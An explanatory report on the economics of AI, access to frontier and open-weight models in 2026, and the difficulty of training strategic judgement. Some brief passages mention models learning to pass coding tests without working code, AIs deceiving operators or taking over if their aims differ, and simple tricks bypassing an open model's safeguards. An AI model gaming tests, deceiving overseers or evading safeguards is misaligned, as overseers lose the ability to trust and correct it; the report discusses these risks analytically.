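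Patel thinks AI may have ended that pattern. He pointed out that an H100 cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though compute had become far more plentiful and chips much better. A smarter model gets more valuable work out of the same chip, so anyone who uses the chip for something else gives up more. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, replied that AI had created new kinds of uses for compute. He called the number of such uses still to come "the ultimate question", and complained that economists have almost no data to answer it.

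Chip rents in 2026 suggest that demand has so far kept up with very fast growth in supply. But a few years of this is weak evidence against half a century of falling value, and the November price cuts show how quickly the balance can shift. If demand did reach a ceiling, investors in chips would suffer, but machine thinking would no longer be scarce, because everyone would have as much as they could use.

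A different problem arises once AI can build chips, power stations and factories itself. The online post *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025) asks what would then happen to the price of chips, electricity and remotely operated robots, which together could do whatever an ambitious adult does, including founding a company. Two well-supported principles of economics give opposite answers.

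One principle is that population growth doesn't make labour worthless, because people keep finding new and productive things to do. If AGI resembles a growing population of capable workers, it will keep finding such things too, and the chips it runs on will stay valuable. The other principle is that manufactured goods tend to get cheaper as factories make more of them. If AGI is a manufactured product, the factories will multiply and its price will drop.

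According to the post, both forces operate at once and the price depends on which is faster. People can make a fortune by building more chips when they are expensive and by finding new uses for them when they are cheap. Neither process stops, so the economy keeps growing, by much more than 100% a year. That contradicts a third principle, drawn from long experience, that economies do not grow anywhere near that fast. This is the "trilemma" in the post's full title, since a person can hold any two of the principles but not all three.

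One commenter objected that calling a price "high" or "low" means nothing without saying what it is compared with. The price of a chip could stay close to the value of the work it does while falling as a share of the whole economy, and then the first two principles would not conflict. The objection to the wording is fair, but for people who live on wages, the practical question is still whether an hour of machine work costs more or less than the hourly wage they need to live on. The post's guess is that it would cost well under ten cents.

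The chip industry is already growing at the kind of rate the post describes. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. But one industry can double in a year by drawing money, electricity and skilled workers from all the others, which the whole economy can't do. Waits for grid connections and power equipment are now delaying data centres. Explosive growth requires machines that can expand grid connections and power equipment as fast as they expand chip production, and the post simply assumes such machines in its definition of AGI.

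### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo worked out where wages would settle if machines could do everything and compute kept growing. The model in Restrepo (2025), *We Won't be Missed*, begins with a simple equation for each kind of work:

work done = L + Q / α

L is the human labour that goes into the work, Q is the compute, and α is the amount of compute needed to replace one unit of labour. For work that no machine can do, α is infinite. Restrepo defines AGI as the point at which α is finite for every kind of work. It may still be enormous, so automating everything becomes possible but not necessarily sensible. Restrepo supposes that enough compute could make up for the absence of even a therapist's human touch, and represents the difficulty by a large α.

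The model then divides work into two classes. Bottleneck work is necessary for growth, so either the amount of it keeps increasing as the economy grows or its price rises without limit. Restrepo suggests energy, food and shelter, logistics, science, national security and decision-making as examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the rest of the economy grows, and its price stays bounded. His examples include the arts, hospitality, design, court work and academic economics.

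The first result is that machines end up doing at least part of all bottleneck work. If machines produced all the energy and people did all the science, energy would become plentiful while science held everything back, because compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. The value of additional science would rise until it was worth moving compute into it, however much compute science needed. People can keep working alongside machines on bottleneck work, and they may have some supplementary work to themselves.

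From then on, human labour adds to output in the same way that extra chips would. Suppose it takes four units of compute to replace an hour of somebody's work. When that person works for an hour, the economy has four units free for the next best use. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output is

Y = A × (Q + the sum of CEU × H over all skills)

Here Q is all the compute in the economy, A is the output added by one more unit of compute, and H is the number of people with a given skill. CEU stands for compute-equivalent units, the compute needed to replace one of these people at the task of theirs that takes the most compute.

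The argument centres on the change from multiplying compute and labour to adding them. In a common textbook model, output before AGI is the square root of the product of compute and labour. A hundredfold increase in compute then makes an extra worker ten times as valuable, because each worker has more compute to work with. In Restrepo's equation, the same increase leaves the value of an extra worker unchanged.

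In this model, a worker's wage is therefore A × CEU, the value of the compute the worker saves. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes four chip-hours, and a chip-hour costs $3, no employer will pay that person more than $12 an hour. The limit rises to $24 if a chip-hour costs $6, and falls to $3 if the cost stays at $3 but better software does the job in one chip-hour.

Supplementary work that people still do pays even less than the limit. Restrepo explained why in a July 2025 draft. If the work were worth more than the compute needed to automate it, somebody would automate it. People keep doing it only because so many are available that their wages are below the cost of that compute.

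Restrepo concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI but would stop rising while the economy continued to grow. Labour's share of total income would shrink towards zero, and nearly all income would go to the owners of compute. The model doesn't include a timeline. By the estimates Restrepo cites, a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains would therefore perform 80,000 to 8 million times as many operations as the computers. The estimate for computers dates from 2023, so the gap has narrowed since, but by this measure people still supply almost all of the total.

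However, the number of operations a brain performs may greatly overstate the computing power needed to replace a worker. When current AI agents succeed at software tasks, they complete them for about 3% of what an engineer would charge. By Restrepo's equation, the wage limit for that kind of task is already far below the engineer's pay. Engineers still earn their salaries because AI agents fail at many of an engineer's other tasks, and the limit depends on the hardest one.

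The model also implies an answer to Trammell's question. The value of a unit of compute settles at A and stays there however much compute exists, because output can always grow by expanding every kind of bottleneck work together. If people ran out of things they wanted, or the world ran out of sites for power stations, A would fall and wages would fall with it. In the second case, the income would go to the owners of the sites.

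### When one task holds back the rest

Long before machines can do everything, they will do some tasks almost for free and others badly or not at all. Charles Jones has argued that the tasks machines can't do well then determine how much the economy gains. He compares production to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. With Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, he applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They concluded that growth may depend more on the essential things that are hard to improve than on the things an economy does well.

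The harmonic mean is a simple way to put numbers on this. Take a firm that needs two equally important tasks, analysis and construction, in amounts a and b:

output = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

Both start at 1, so output is 1. Then AI makes analysis more and more plentiful while construction stays the same:

| Amount of analysis | Output | Share of income going to construction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
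| 2 | 1.33 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 100% |

Free analysis can at most double output, and a tenfold increase in analysis already delivers most of that gain. The last column assumes that each task is paid according to how much output a little more of it would add. Analysis earns almost nothing because the firm has so much of it, and nearly all the income goes to the builders.

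The twofold limit on output holds only while the amount of construction is fixed. If there are as many analysts as builders and the analysts retrain as builders, construction also doubles and output reaches four times its original level. The limit also depends on how much of the work AI can do. With many equally important tasks, making three-quarters of them free raises output at most fourfold, and making nine-tenths free raises it at most tenfold. Estimates of AI's benefit therefore depend heavily on the last few tasks, which are also the hardest to predict.

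How easily one task can replace another matters just as much. If extra analysis could fully replace construction, output would grow without limit. Using the harmonic mean implies that it mostly can't. That seems right for a builder with a hundred perfect plans and one crane, but wrong for a software firm that can avoid writing half its code by planning better.

Restrepo and Jones can both be right. Construction and analysis are bottlenecks by Restrepo's definition, and in his account machines eventually do both. Jones's argument covers the period before then, which could last years or generations.

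### What intelligence cannot hurry

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five things that could hold back even the country of geniuses. One is the speed of the physical world. Biology experiments have to wait for cells to divide and animals to grow, just as the baker needed some months at a market stall to learn who walked past. Another is missing data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose among them, so cleverer physicists would mainly produce more theories.

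Some systems are also chaotic, meaning tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later. Amodei thinks a very powerful AI could forecast such a system only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today. Laws, clinical trials, habits and public fears also slow progress, sometimes for good reasons, and an AI that respects people can't just override these constraints. Physical law sets fixed limits too, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

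Amodei doesn't think most of these limits are permanent, though physical laws are. He expects the others to constrain intelligence at first, but less and less as it finds ways around them. For example, researchers might learn what they need from cells in a dish instead of live animals. They could also design instruments to collect missing data, or improve how trials are run.

The computing industry gives this reply some support. When chips were short, engineers got 14 times as much out of the same chip by changing its software. Data centres take a long time to fit out, so NVIDIA has begun having partners install and test the equipment inside containers at the factory. According to Eastmoney, NVIDIA forecasts that this will cut on-site work from six months to as little as 14 days. But the forecast applies to sites that already have power, cooling and network connections. A firm that gets round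 one delay still has to wait on the next, such as a grid connection, which involves a utility, a regulator and often the neighbours.

The harmonic mean also shows why people would try so hard to use spare intelligence to ease the last bottleneck. When analysis and construction are equal, a 1% increase in construction raises output by about 0.5%. Once analysis is free, the same increase raises output by 1%. Whether more intelligence helps depends on the bottleneck. Better design can shorten a building job, but a study of whether a drug is safe over ten years takes ten years unless someone finds an earlier sign to measure and regulators agree to trust it.

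Amodei forecasts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. If half the time that research now takes were waiting that nobody could shorten, even instant and perfect thought could only double its speed. For a tenfold speed-up, such waiting could make up no more than a tenth of the current time. Research in this field involves a lot of waiting, so his forecast requires ways to avoid nearly all of it.

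## Who can use the strongest models

Chips and electricity limit how much machine intelligence exists. Developers and governments also decide who may use it, and in December 2026 access to AI models comes in four kinds:

| Access | Who has it | Example | How far behind unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | The developer's own staff | The research version of Claude that proved the Riemann hypothesis | – |
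| Restricted | Organisations that the developer has vetted, sometimes with government approval | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Unknown |
| Public | Customers and, for some models, free users | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown |
| Open-weight | Anyone with enough chips | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About three months more than public models |

A restricted model may be no more capable than a public one. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model at the same price. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Using Fable instead of Mythos may therefore limit a security researcher a lot, but it hardly affects an accountant.

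### The unknown lead of unreleased models

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Mills cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

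Nobody outside the companies can say how many months ahead "far more powerful" means. Public rankings generally date a model from its release, so they don't show when staff first had it. The companies also have reasons to keep the dates secret. When they disclosed a set of cryptographic discoveries in December, they withheld the exact timelines. A single number might not describe the gap anyway, because a research model could be far ahead in mathematics and no better than Fable at drafting contracts.

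Past releases give a rough minimum for how long the public waits to use the strongest models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released a public model of the same class about two months later, on 9 June. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the announcement, so their lead over the public was longer.

Employees can do a lot with such a head start. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September that before its general release, GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage". *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) recounts that OpenAI moved some plans forward by six months because Astra had raised productivity so much. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside developers pay. Sottiaux had a product to promote, and a changed schedule is weak evidence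 of how much the model contributed. Still, few outside firms could spend that much on every researcher, and none could buy Astra at the time.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and released models to widen. Releasing a model takes work that contributes little to research, such as building safeguards, arranging secure access through cloud companies and training the model to make slides. Each release may also provoke a public backlash if it threatens more jobs. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first also has comparatively little to gain from selling its current model. Anthropic has kept selling new models, however, including three versions of Fable since June.

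Patel proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. His reply to employees who think the best models are too dangerous to release is that such models are even less fit to build the next generation. This is a good answer if the worry is that a model will deceive the people who run it, but a weaker one if the worry is misuse, because a company can choose its researchers more carefully than its customers.

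### Measuring the open-weight lag

The lag between public and open-weight models is easier to measure, because both have release dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on an index kept by Artificial Analysis and looks up when a publicly available proprietary model first did at least as well:

lag = date of the count − date when a public proprietary model first reached that score

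Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. When Raschka counted again on 3 December, no open model had beaten Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scores 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

Fable 5.2 led the index on the same day with 368. As yaroslavvb (2026) notes in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, this kind of lag applies to one level of ability and doesn't measure the distance to the frontier. Kimi was 93 days late in reaching a level that Anthropic had already passed by 31 points. The lag also doesn't mean that an open model will match Fable 5.2 in 93 days.

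Epoch AI found in May that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months, using METR's time horizons. The length of the tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months, or 0.8 of a doubling, means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can.

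Mozilla also finds that the horizons of open models double faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Other evidence gives little reason to expect this. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from about three months in October 2025, as listed in *Open-weight models*, to four months the following May.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a leading company develops a new way of training models and jumps ahead, then other developers work out what it did and catch up. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that, in each era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. This is good evidence that methods spread faster than they used to. But by the time an open model matches the first model of an era,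 the leaders may have something better.

The lag also depends on the skill:

- In cybersecurity it is six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
- On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months.
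- On expert-graded office work, Mozilla gives Fable 5 a lead of 92 Elo points over Kimi K3. (Elo is the rating system used in chess.) On the usual formula, Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

A person who downloads a model also needs the hardware to run it. According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on a single server scores 10 points below the leader on the main Artificial Analysis index, and the best that runs on a single chip scores 23 points below.

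### How access changed during 2026

In April, Anthropic chose to offer Mythos Preview only to defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing, because the model could find weaknesses in software and build complete attacks on them without human help. Glasswing began with about 50 partners, including large technology, security and financial firms, and in June Anthropic announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

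On 9 June, Anthropic judged its safeguards good enough to release Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to a small group of partners. In recent tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Public access lasted three days. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline.

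On the same day, OpenAI announced that only about 20 customers, all approved by the Trump administration, could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing company by company who got the newest models, with no law or process behind those decisions. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research on Fable and found no risks beyond those already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

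In July, CNBC reported that the government was also controlling the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar scheme. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). If the sources were right, a security firm that wanted the strongest tools needed approval from both the developer and the administration.

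Public access has since recovered. By September, anyone could buy Fable 5.1, and organisations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through standing programmes. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety practices, but its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

By then anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could also build complete attacks on its own. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic, which published the analysis, competes with Zhipu, but independent testing supports the main finding. In tests at Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox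 browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders a head start of five months at most. Even that had some value, because defenders could use the time to fix weaknesses permanently.

The restrictions now extend to what models discover. On 30 November, Anthropic said that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was impractical. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the US National Security Agency called for faster encryption upgrades two days later, citing private disclosures from AI companies.

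In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found other weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new quantum-resistant standards. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A customer who later buys an equally capable model may therefore be unable to repeat the work.

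The companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned. They know exactly what is weak and can decide which systems to move first. Everyone else has only the general advice to upgrade.

### China's access to computing

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. These figures are based on where the chips are, so China's share excludes chips that Chinese companies used in data centres abroad before the American ban of 2026.

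Yet Chinese companies make the best open-weight models despite a shortage of chips, and those models are not far behind the best public ones. One reason is that the companies can learn from the leaders. Cloutier and colleagues point to reverse engineering and to distillation, which requires access to a stronger model. If American companies kept their best models internal, as some employees want, distillation would be harder, and everyone who relies on Chinese open-weight models could fall further behind.

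Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If the United States and China ran the same model on the same share of their compute, the United States could run about seven copies for every one in China. China could therefore have models nearly as good as American ones and still have much less machine labour.

### Wide availability and its limits

AI is already widely available for ordinary purposes. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, many of whom use ChatGPT for free. Competition protects customers because someone refused by one company can try another. Open weights protect them more, because no government can take back a model that people have already downloaded. By contrast, the June order removed Fable 5 within days of its launch.

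Open models are also widely used. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August, counted by tokens, were open-weight. In a survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open software and OpenRouter handles only part of the market, but Mozilla also reports from the same survey that open models reach production (use in a finished product) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes the gap more to the tools for running open models than to the models' ability.

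User counts don't measure how much each person can use. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) writes that he pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and that it eventually stops answering for hours or even days. A plan with five times the allowance costs $100 a month, which he feels he can't really afford. He worries that if AI agents come to manage people's money and deal with government offices for them, richer people will be able to get more done.

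OpenAI's own researchers are far less constrained. At $600 a day, the median researcher would use about $12,000 of inference in a month of 20 working days. The gap in use is likely to be large, though probably not 600 to one, because subscriptions and token prices aren't directly comparable. The researcher also gets the newer model.

These limits affect people differently. A baker who wants a market study can use a public model, or an open one that is three months older, and will probably never reach a usage cap. A small security firm needs approval for the cyber abilities it wants most. A mathematician trying to solve a famous problem may be competing with someone who has a model that only people inside one company can use.

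### What a three-month lead is worth

As Patel points out, the same gap in time means a bigger gap in ability when progress is faster. METR's time horizons can put rough numbers on this. If the length of task that models can handle keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

leader's task length ÷ follower's task length = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the follower can handle tasks that take a person eight hours, and the leader is three months ahead:

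| Task length doubles every | Leader's advantage | Tasks the leader can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.09 times | 8.7 hours |
| 12 months | 1.19 times | 9.5 hours |
| 5.5 months | 1.46 times | 11.7 hours |
| 3 months | 2 times | 16 hours |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 hours |

At the slowest rate, the leader can do almost nothing that the follower can't. At the fastest rate, the leader can give a model more than a week's work at a time, while the follower must split the same job into pieces that each take days.

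Progress sped up in 2026. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. It then rose about 2.2 points a month, reaching 174 with Fable 5.2 by November. A three-month lead therefore amounted to about 3 points in the earlier period and nearly 7 in the later one. Fable 5.1 had scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so Anthropic's customers gained about as much in ten weeks as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

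A lead also matters more when its results last. The baker loses little by waiting three months for a slightly better study. But a defender who finds a flaw three months before attackers do can fix it permanently, and an attacker who finds it first can keep whatever he steals. Those results last even if the other side later catches up completely.

A company with the strongest model could also use it to extend its lead. Suppose it has sole use of the model for three months, and its research goes 50% faster. It would do four and a half months of work in that time, putting it another six weeks ahead. If it repeated this with every model, its lead would keep growing. But experiments need chips as well as ideas, so faster thinking may speed up research by much less than 50%. Rivals may also copy the company's methods.

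There is little sign so far of a runaway lead among released models. The best open models were about three months behind the best released models in October 2025, four in May 2026 and three again in December. Progress was faster by then, so a three-month gap probably represented a larger difference in ability than it had a year before. These figures also exclude unreleased models, which a company could be using to pull further ahead.

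## Why strategy may be harder to train than other skills

Much of the recent progress in AI reasoning has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers call the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each attempt, and the training process makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes suitable checks such as running a proof through a proof checker, running code against tests, and recording who won a game.

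Suppose a model writes eight proofs of a theorem and two pass the checker. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average score is 0.25. One common training method subtracts that average from each score, so the two passing proofs get +0.75 and the six failing ones get −0.25. The model then shifts towards whatever the passing proofs had in common. This can go wrong. In coding tasks, for example, a model may learn to write code that passes the tests without working properly. But every attempt gets a clear score, often within minutes, and the developer can repeat the exercise with thousands of other theorems.

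A developer who wanted to train a model to advise bakers on second shops would have much less feedback to train it on. Nobody knows for a year or two whether a shop has succeeded, and most bakers open a second shop once, if at all. The shop may fail because the council dug up the road, or do well because a rival retired. If the baker takes the corner site and makes a modest profit, she never finds out what she would have made next to the station, so she can't tell whether the advice was good. All these problems are worse for larger decisions, since a government can't join an alliance eight times and compare each result with the average.

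### How many decisions it takes to tell skill from luck

Imagine a strategist who makes yes-or-no decisions and is right 55% of the time, when a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The number of independent decisions needed to tell the two apart is roughly

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

where p is how often the strategist is right. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test mistakes a coin for something else only one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real strategist four times in five. With p at 0.55, n is about 780.

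| How often the strategist is right | Decisions needed | Years, at ten major decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 490 |
| 55% | 780 | 78 |
| 60% | 190 | 19 |
| 70% | 47 | 5 |

A career may be long enough to distinguish an outstanding strategist from a lucky one, but it is usually too short to identify one who is merely good. Luck also makes strategy harder to train. If a sound plan succeeds 55% of the time, a developer who rewards results will discourage it 45% of the time.

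An AI model has one advantage over a human strategist here, because copies of it can advise 780 bakers in the same month. But the results wouldn't be independent. A recession hits all the shops together, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, then n decisions carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, the 780 decisions are worth about 89, and even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 100. A developer could get round part of this by giving some of the bakers a different adviser, chosen at random, since a recession would hurt both groups equally. Companies run trials like this on small choices such as the layout of a web page. It is hard to see how anyone could run one on mergers or treaties.

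### Wei Dai's comparison with philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography who has long written about AI safety, compares high-level strategy with philosophy in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026). Dai argues that reality provides little or no feedback in either subject, so training has to rely on human evaluators' opinions of the answers. Strategy may still be much easier than philosophy, because people have a clearer idea of what a good strategy should achieve than of what would settle a philosophical question. High-level strategy also extends lower-level strategy, which is easier to train.

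The continuity argument is the less certain one. A model can learn to haggle over a price, or to put the steps of a software project in a sensible order, from results that arrive the same day. Some of that surely helps with a ten-year plan. But a bluff that wins a better price today may be a bad habit when dealing with the same supplier for ten years, and the same-day result doesn't show this.

Strategists can get very little feedback, as an argument about an old plan illustrates. Around 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small AI safety group, hoped to build its own world-changing AI with good goals. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai argues that people had enough reason at the time to see that the plan was bad, and wonders why so few objected. A commenter replied that listing the plan's faults proves little, because its supporters thought every other plan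 was worse. Others doubted that building such an AI had ever been the group's main plan. About twelve years later, well-informed people still disagreed about whether the plan was a mistake, and even about what it had been.

Dai sees the episode as a sign that humans are much worse at strategy than at technology, and fears that AIs will have the same imbalance. An AI that learns mostly from checkable rewards could speed up the invention of dangerous technologies well before it could give sound advice on whether to build them. Dai adds that if people were bad at philosophy but good at strategy, they could at least recognise that they might be overlooking serious dangers, and slow down.

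The 2026 post suggests that strategically competent AIs might realise that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems, is too dangerous for now, and might help people arrange a pause. Dai warns that the proposal depends on those AIs sharing human aims. If they don't, better strategy makes it easier for them to take over. One commenter agreed that strategic competence increases this danger, but expected AIs to become more strategically competent whatever anyone did. If so, developers gain little safety by not training it.

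Another commenter feared that developers would respond to an AI's objections by training it to underestimate the risks. This seems a real hazard of relying on human evaluators, and it can arise without bad intent if the evaluators have a stake in the answer. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that, as a stopgap, people could keep making the high-level strategic choices while AIs do most of the other work. People who did this would be slower than competitors who hand everything over to AIs.

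### Whether strategy will follow general ability

Several commenters on Dai's post doubted that strategy needs special attention. One expected strategic competence to "largely track general model capabilities". Another didn't see why AIs wouldn't "just breeze past" the level Dai has in mind, and a third thought that better general reasoning might be enough.

Ozzie Gooen had already argued in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025) that people underrate AI's potential to automate high-level strategic thinking. Gooen, who builds tools for analysing decisions, uses "AI intellectual" for software that could do the strategic analysis of a management consultant, policy researcher or public commentator. The writers he most trusts rely mainly on public information and careful analysis, which he thinks software could imitate. He also thinks the human standard is lower than it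 looks. He estimates that most executives spend less than 20% of their time on high-level strategy, and companies probably chose them for many other skills.

This is partly right, since a strategist needs to know a lot of history, law and psychology, and each generation of models contains more of that knowledge. But gains in general ability may not improve every skill at the same pace. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. Gooen himself can imagine "idiot savants" that make a great deal of money from coding or finance while reasoning badly about much else. And the commenter who defended the 2013 plan had noticed that, among people, raw intelligence and good decisions about AI risk seem "somewhat orthogonal", meaning only weakly related.

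benwr raised a more specific doubt about AI that improves itself too quickly to interact much with people. Such an AI would have to learn mostly from records of how people responded to others, not from their responses to its own moves. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* calls this "off-policy" learning. A faster computer can check code sooner, but a trade union still takes weeks to hold a vote. An AI that makes ten years of software progress in three months still gets only three months of human reactions.

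Benwr doesn't find it plausible that this would keep an AI from becoming superhuman at strategy. The written record covers an enormous number of negotiations, elections and wars, and more than a billion people a week now talk to chatbots. But most of those conversations are short, and the developer seldom learns what the person did next or how it turned out.

### Forecasts as a source of feedback

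Gooen argues that strategy can be partly checked, in response to the claim that AI improves only at checkable tasks. Coding models have also improved at skills no test fully measures, such as writing code that others can maintain. For strategy, he would test how well an AI forecasts events, plays complex games such as *Civilization V*, and predicts what particular experts would conclude after thinking a question through. Lighter checks include looking for contradictions in its arguments and comparing its answers with those of larger models.

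Forecasting is the most promising of these because the correct answer eventually becomes known. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model from July 2025, on 1,028 events from the betting site Polymarket. The model searched news published up to a given date, gave a probability for each possible outcome, and was scored against what happened. Asking about the same events on different dates produced 3,965 forecasting tasks, but tasks about the same event share an outcome, so they are far from independent.

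The mark was the Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. It rewards honesty about uncertainty. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% will score 0.42 on average, a forecast of 50% will score 0.50, and a forecast of 100% will score 0.60. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that forecasts of 70% can be judged only as a group, because about three such events in ten shouldn't happen. It also warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise whatever occurred.

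On a separate set of 230 later events, training improved the score from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771, so the original model was hardly better than that and had large errors to correct. Turning a good forecaster into an excellent one would probably take many more events. Still, most strategists see fewer than 1,028 major decisions resolved in a lifetime, and an AI can get through that many events quickly.

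How quickly a forecasting model gets feedback depends partly on which questions it is asked. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a model makes forecasts each evening about the following day and learns from the answers once they are known. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained a model on the outcomes of real events and found that it forecast better than a much larger model of the same generation, but only on questions with two possible outcomes.

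Questions that take ten years to resolve are much harder to use. If a question already has an answer, the model may have read it during its original training. Ye and colleagues avoided this by using only events from after the model's release, which limited their forecast dates to a period of seven months. A developer could train a new model only on text from before, for example, 2015 and ask it about the decade that followed. Redwood Research proposes very early data cut-offs to test whether AIs can reproduce past discoveries. But each such model is expensive to train, and the number of past decades to ask about is limited.

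Strategy requires forecasts of what each option would lead to, and many of these are never checked because the option isn't taken. Anyone can check a forecast of next year's flour price by waiting, but a baker deciding whether to open on the corner or at the station needs to forecast her earnings at both sites, and she will learn the result for at most one. The missing results aren't a random sample, because she picks the site that looks better. A model trained only on the shops that bakers chose to open could stay badly wrong about the ones they avoided.

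### Games, and skills that carry over

Games can supply the missing alternatives because a computer can replay a position many times. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to invent and check 26 new two-player games. It then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, first on games that a larger model had played against itself, and then by having the small model play against a copy of itself. The small model's average score on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning rose from 45.5 to 64.9.

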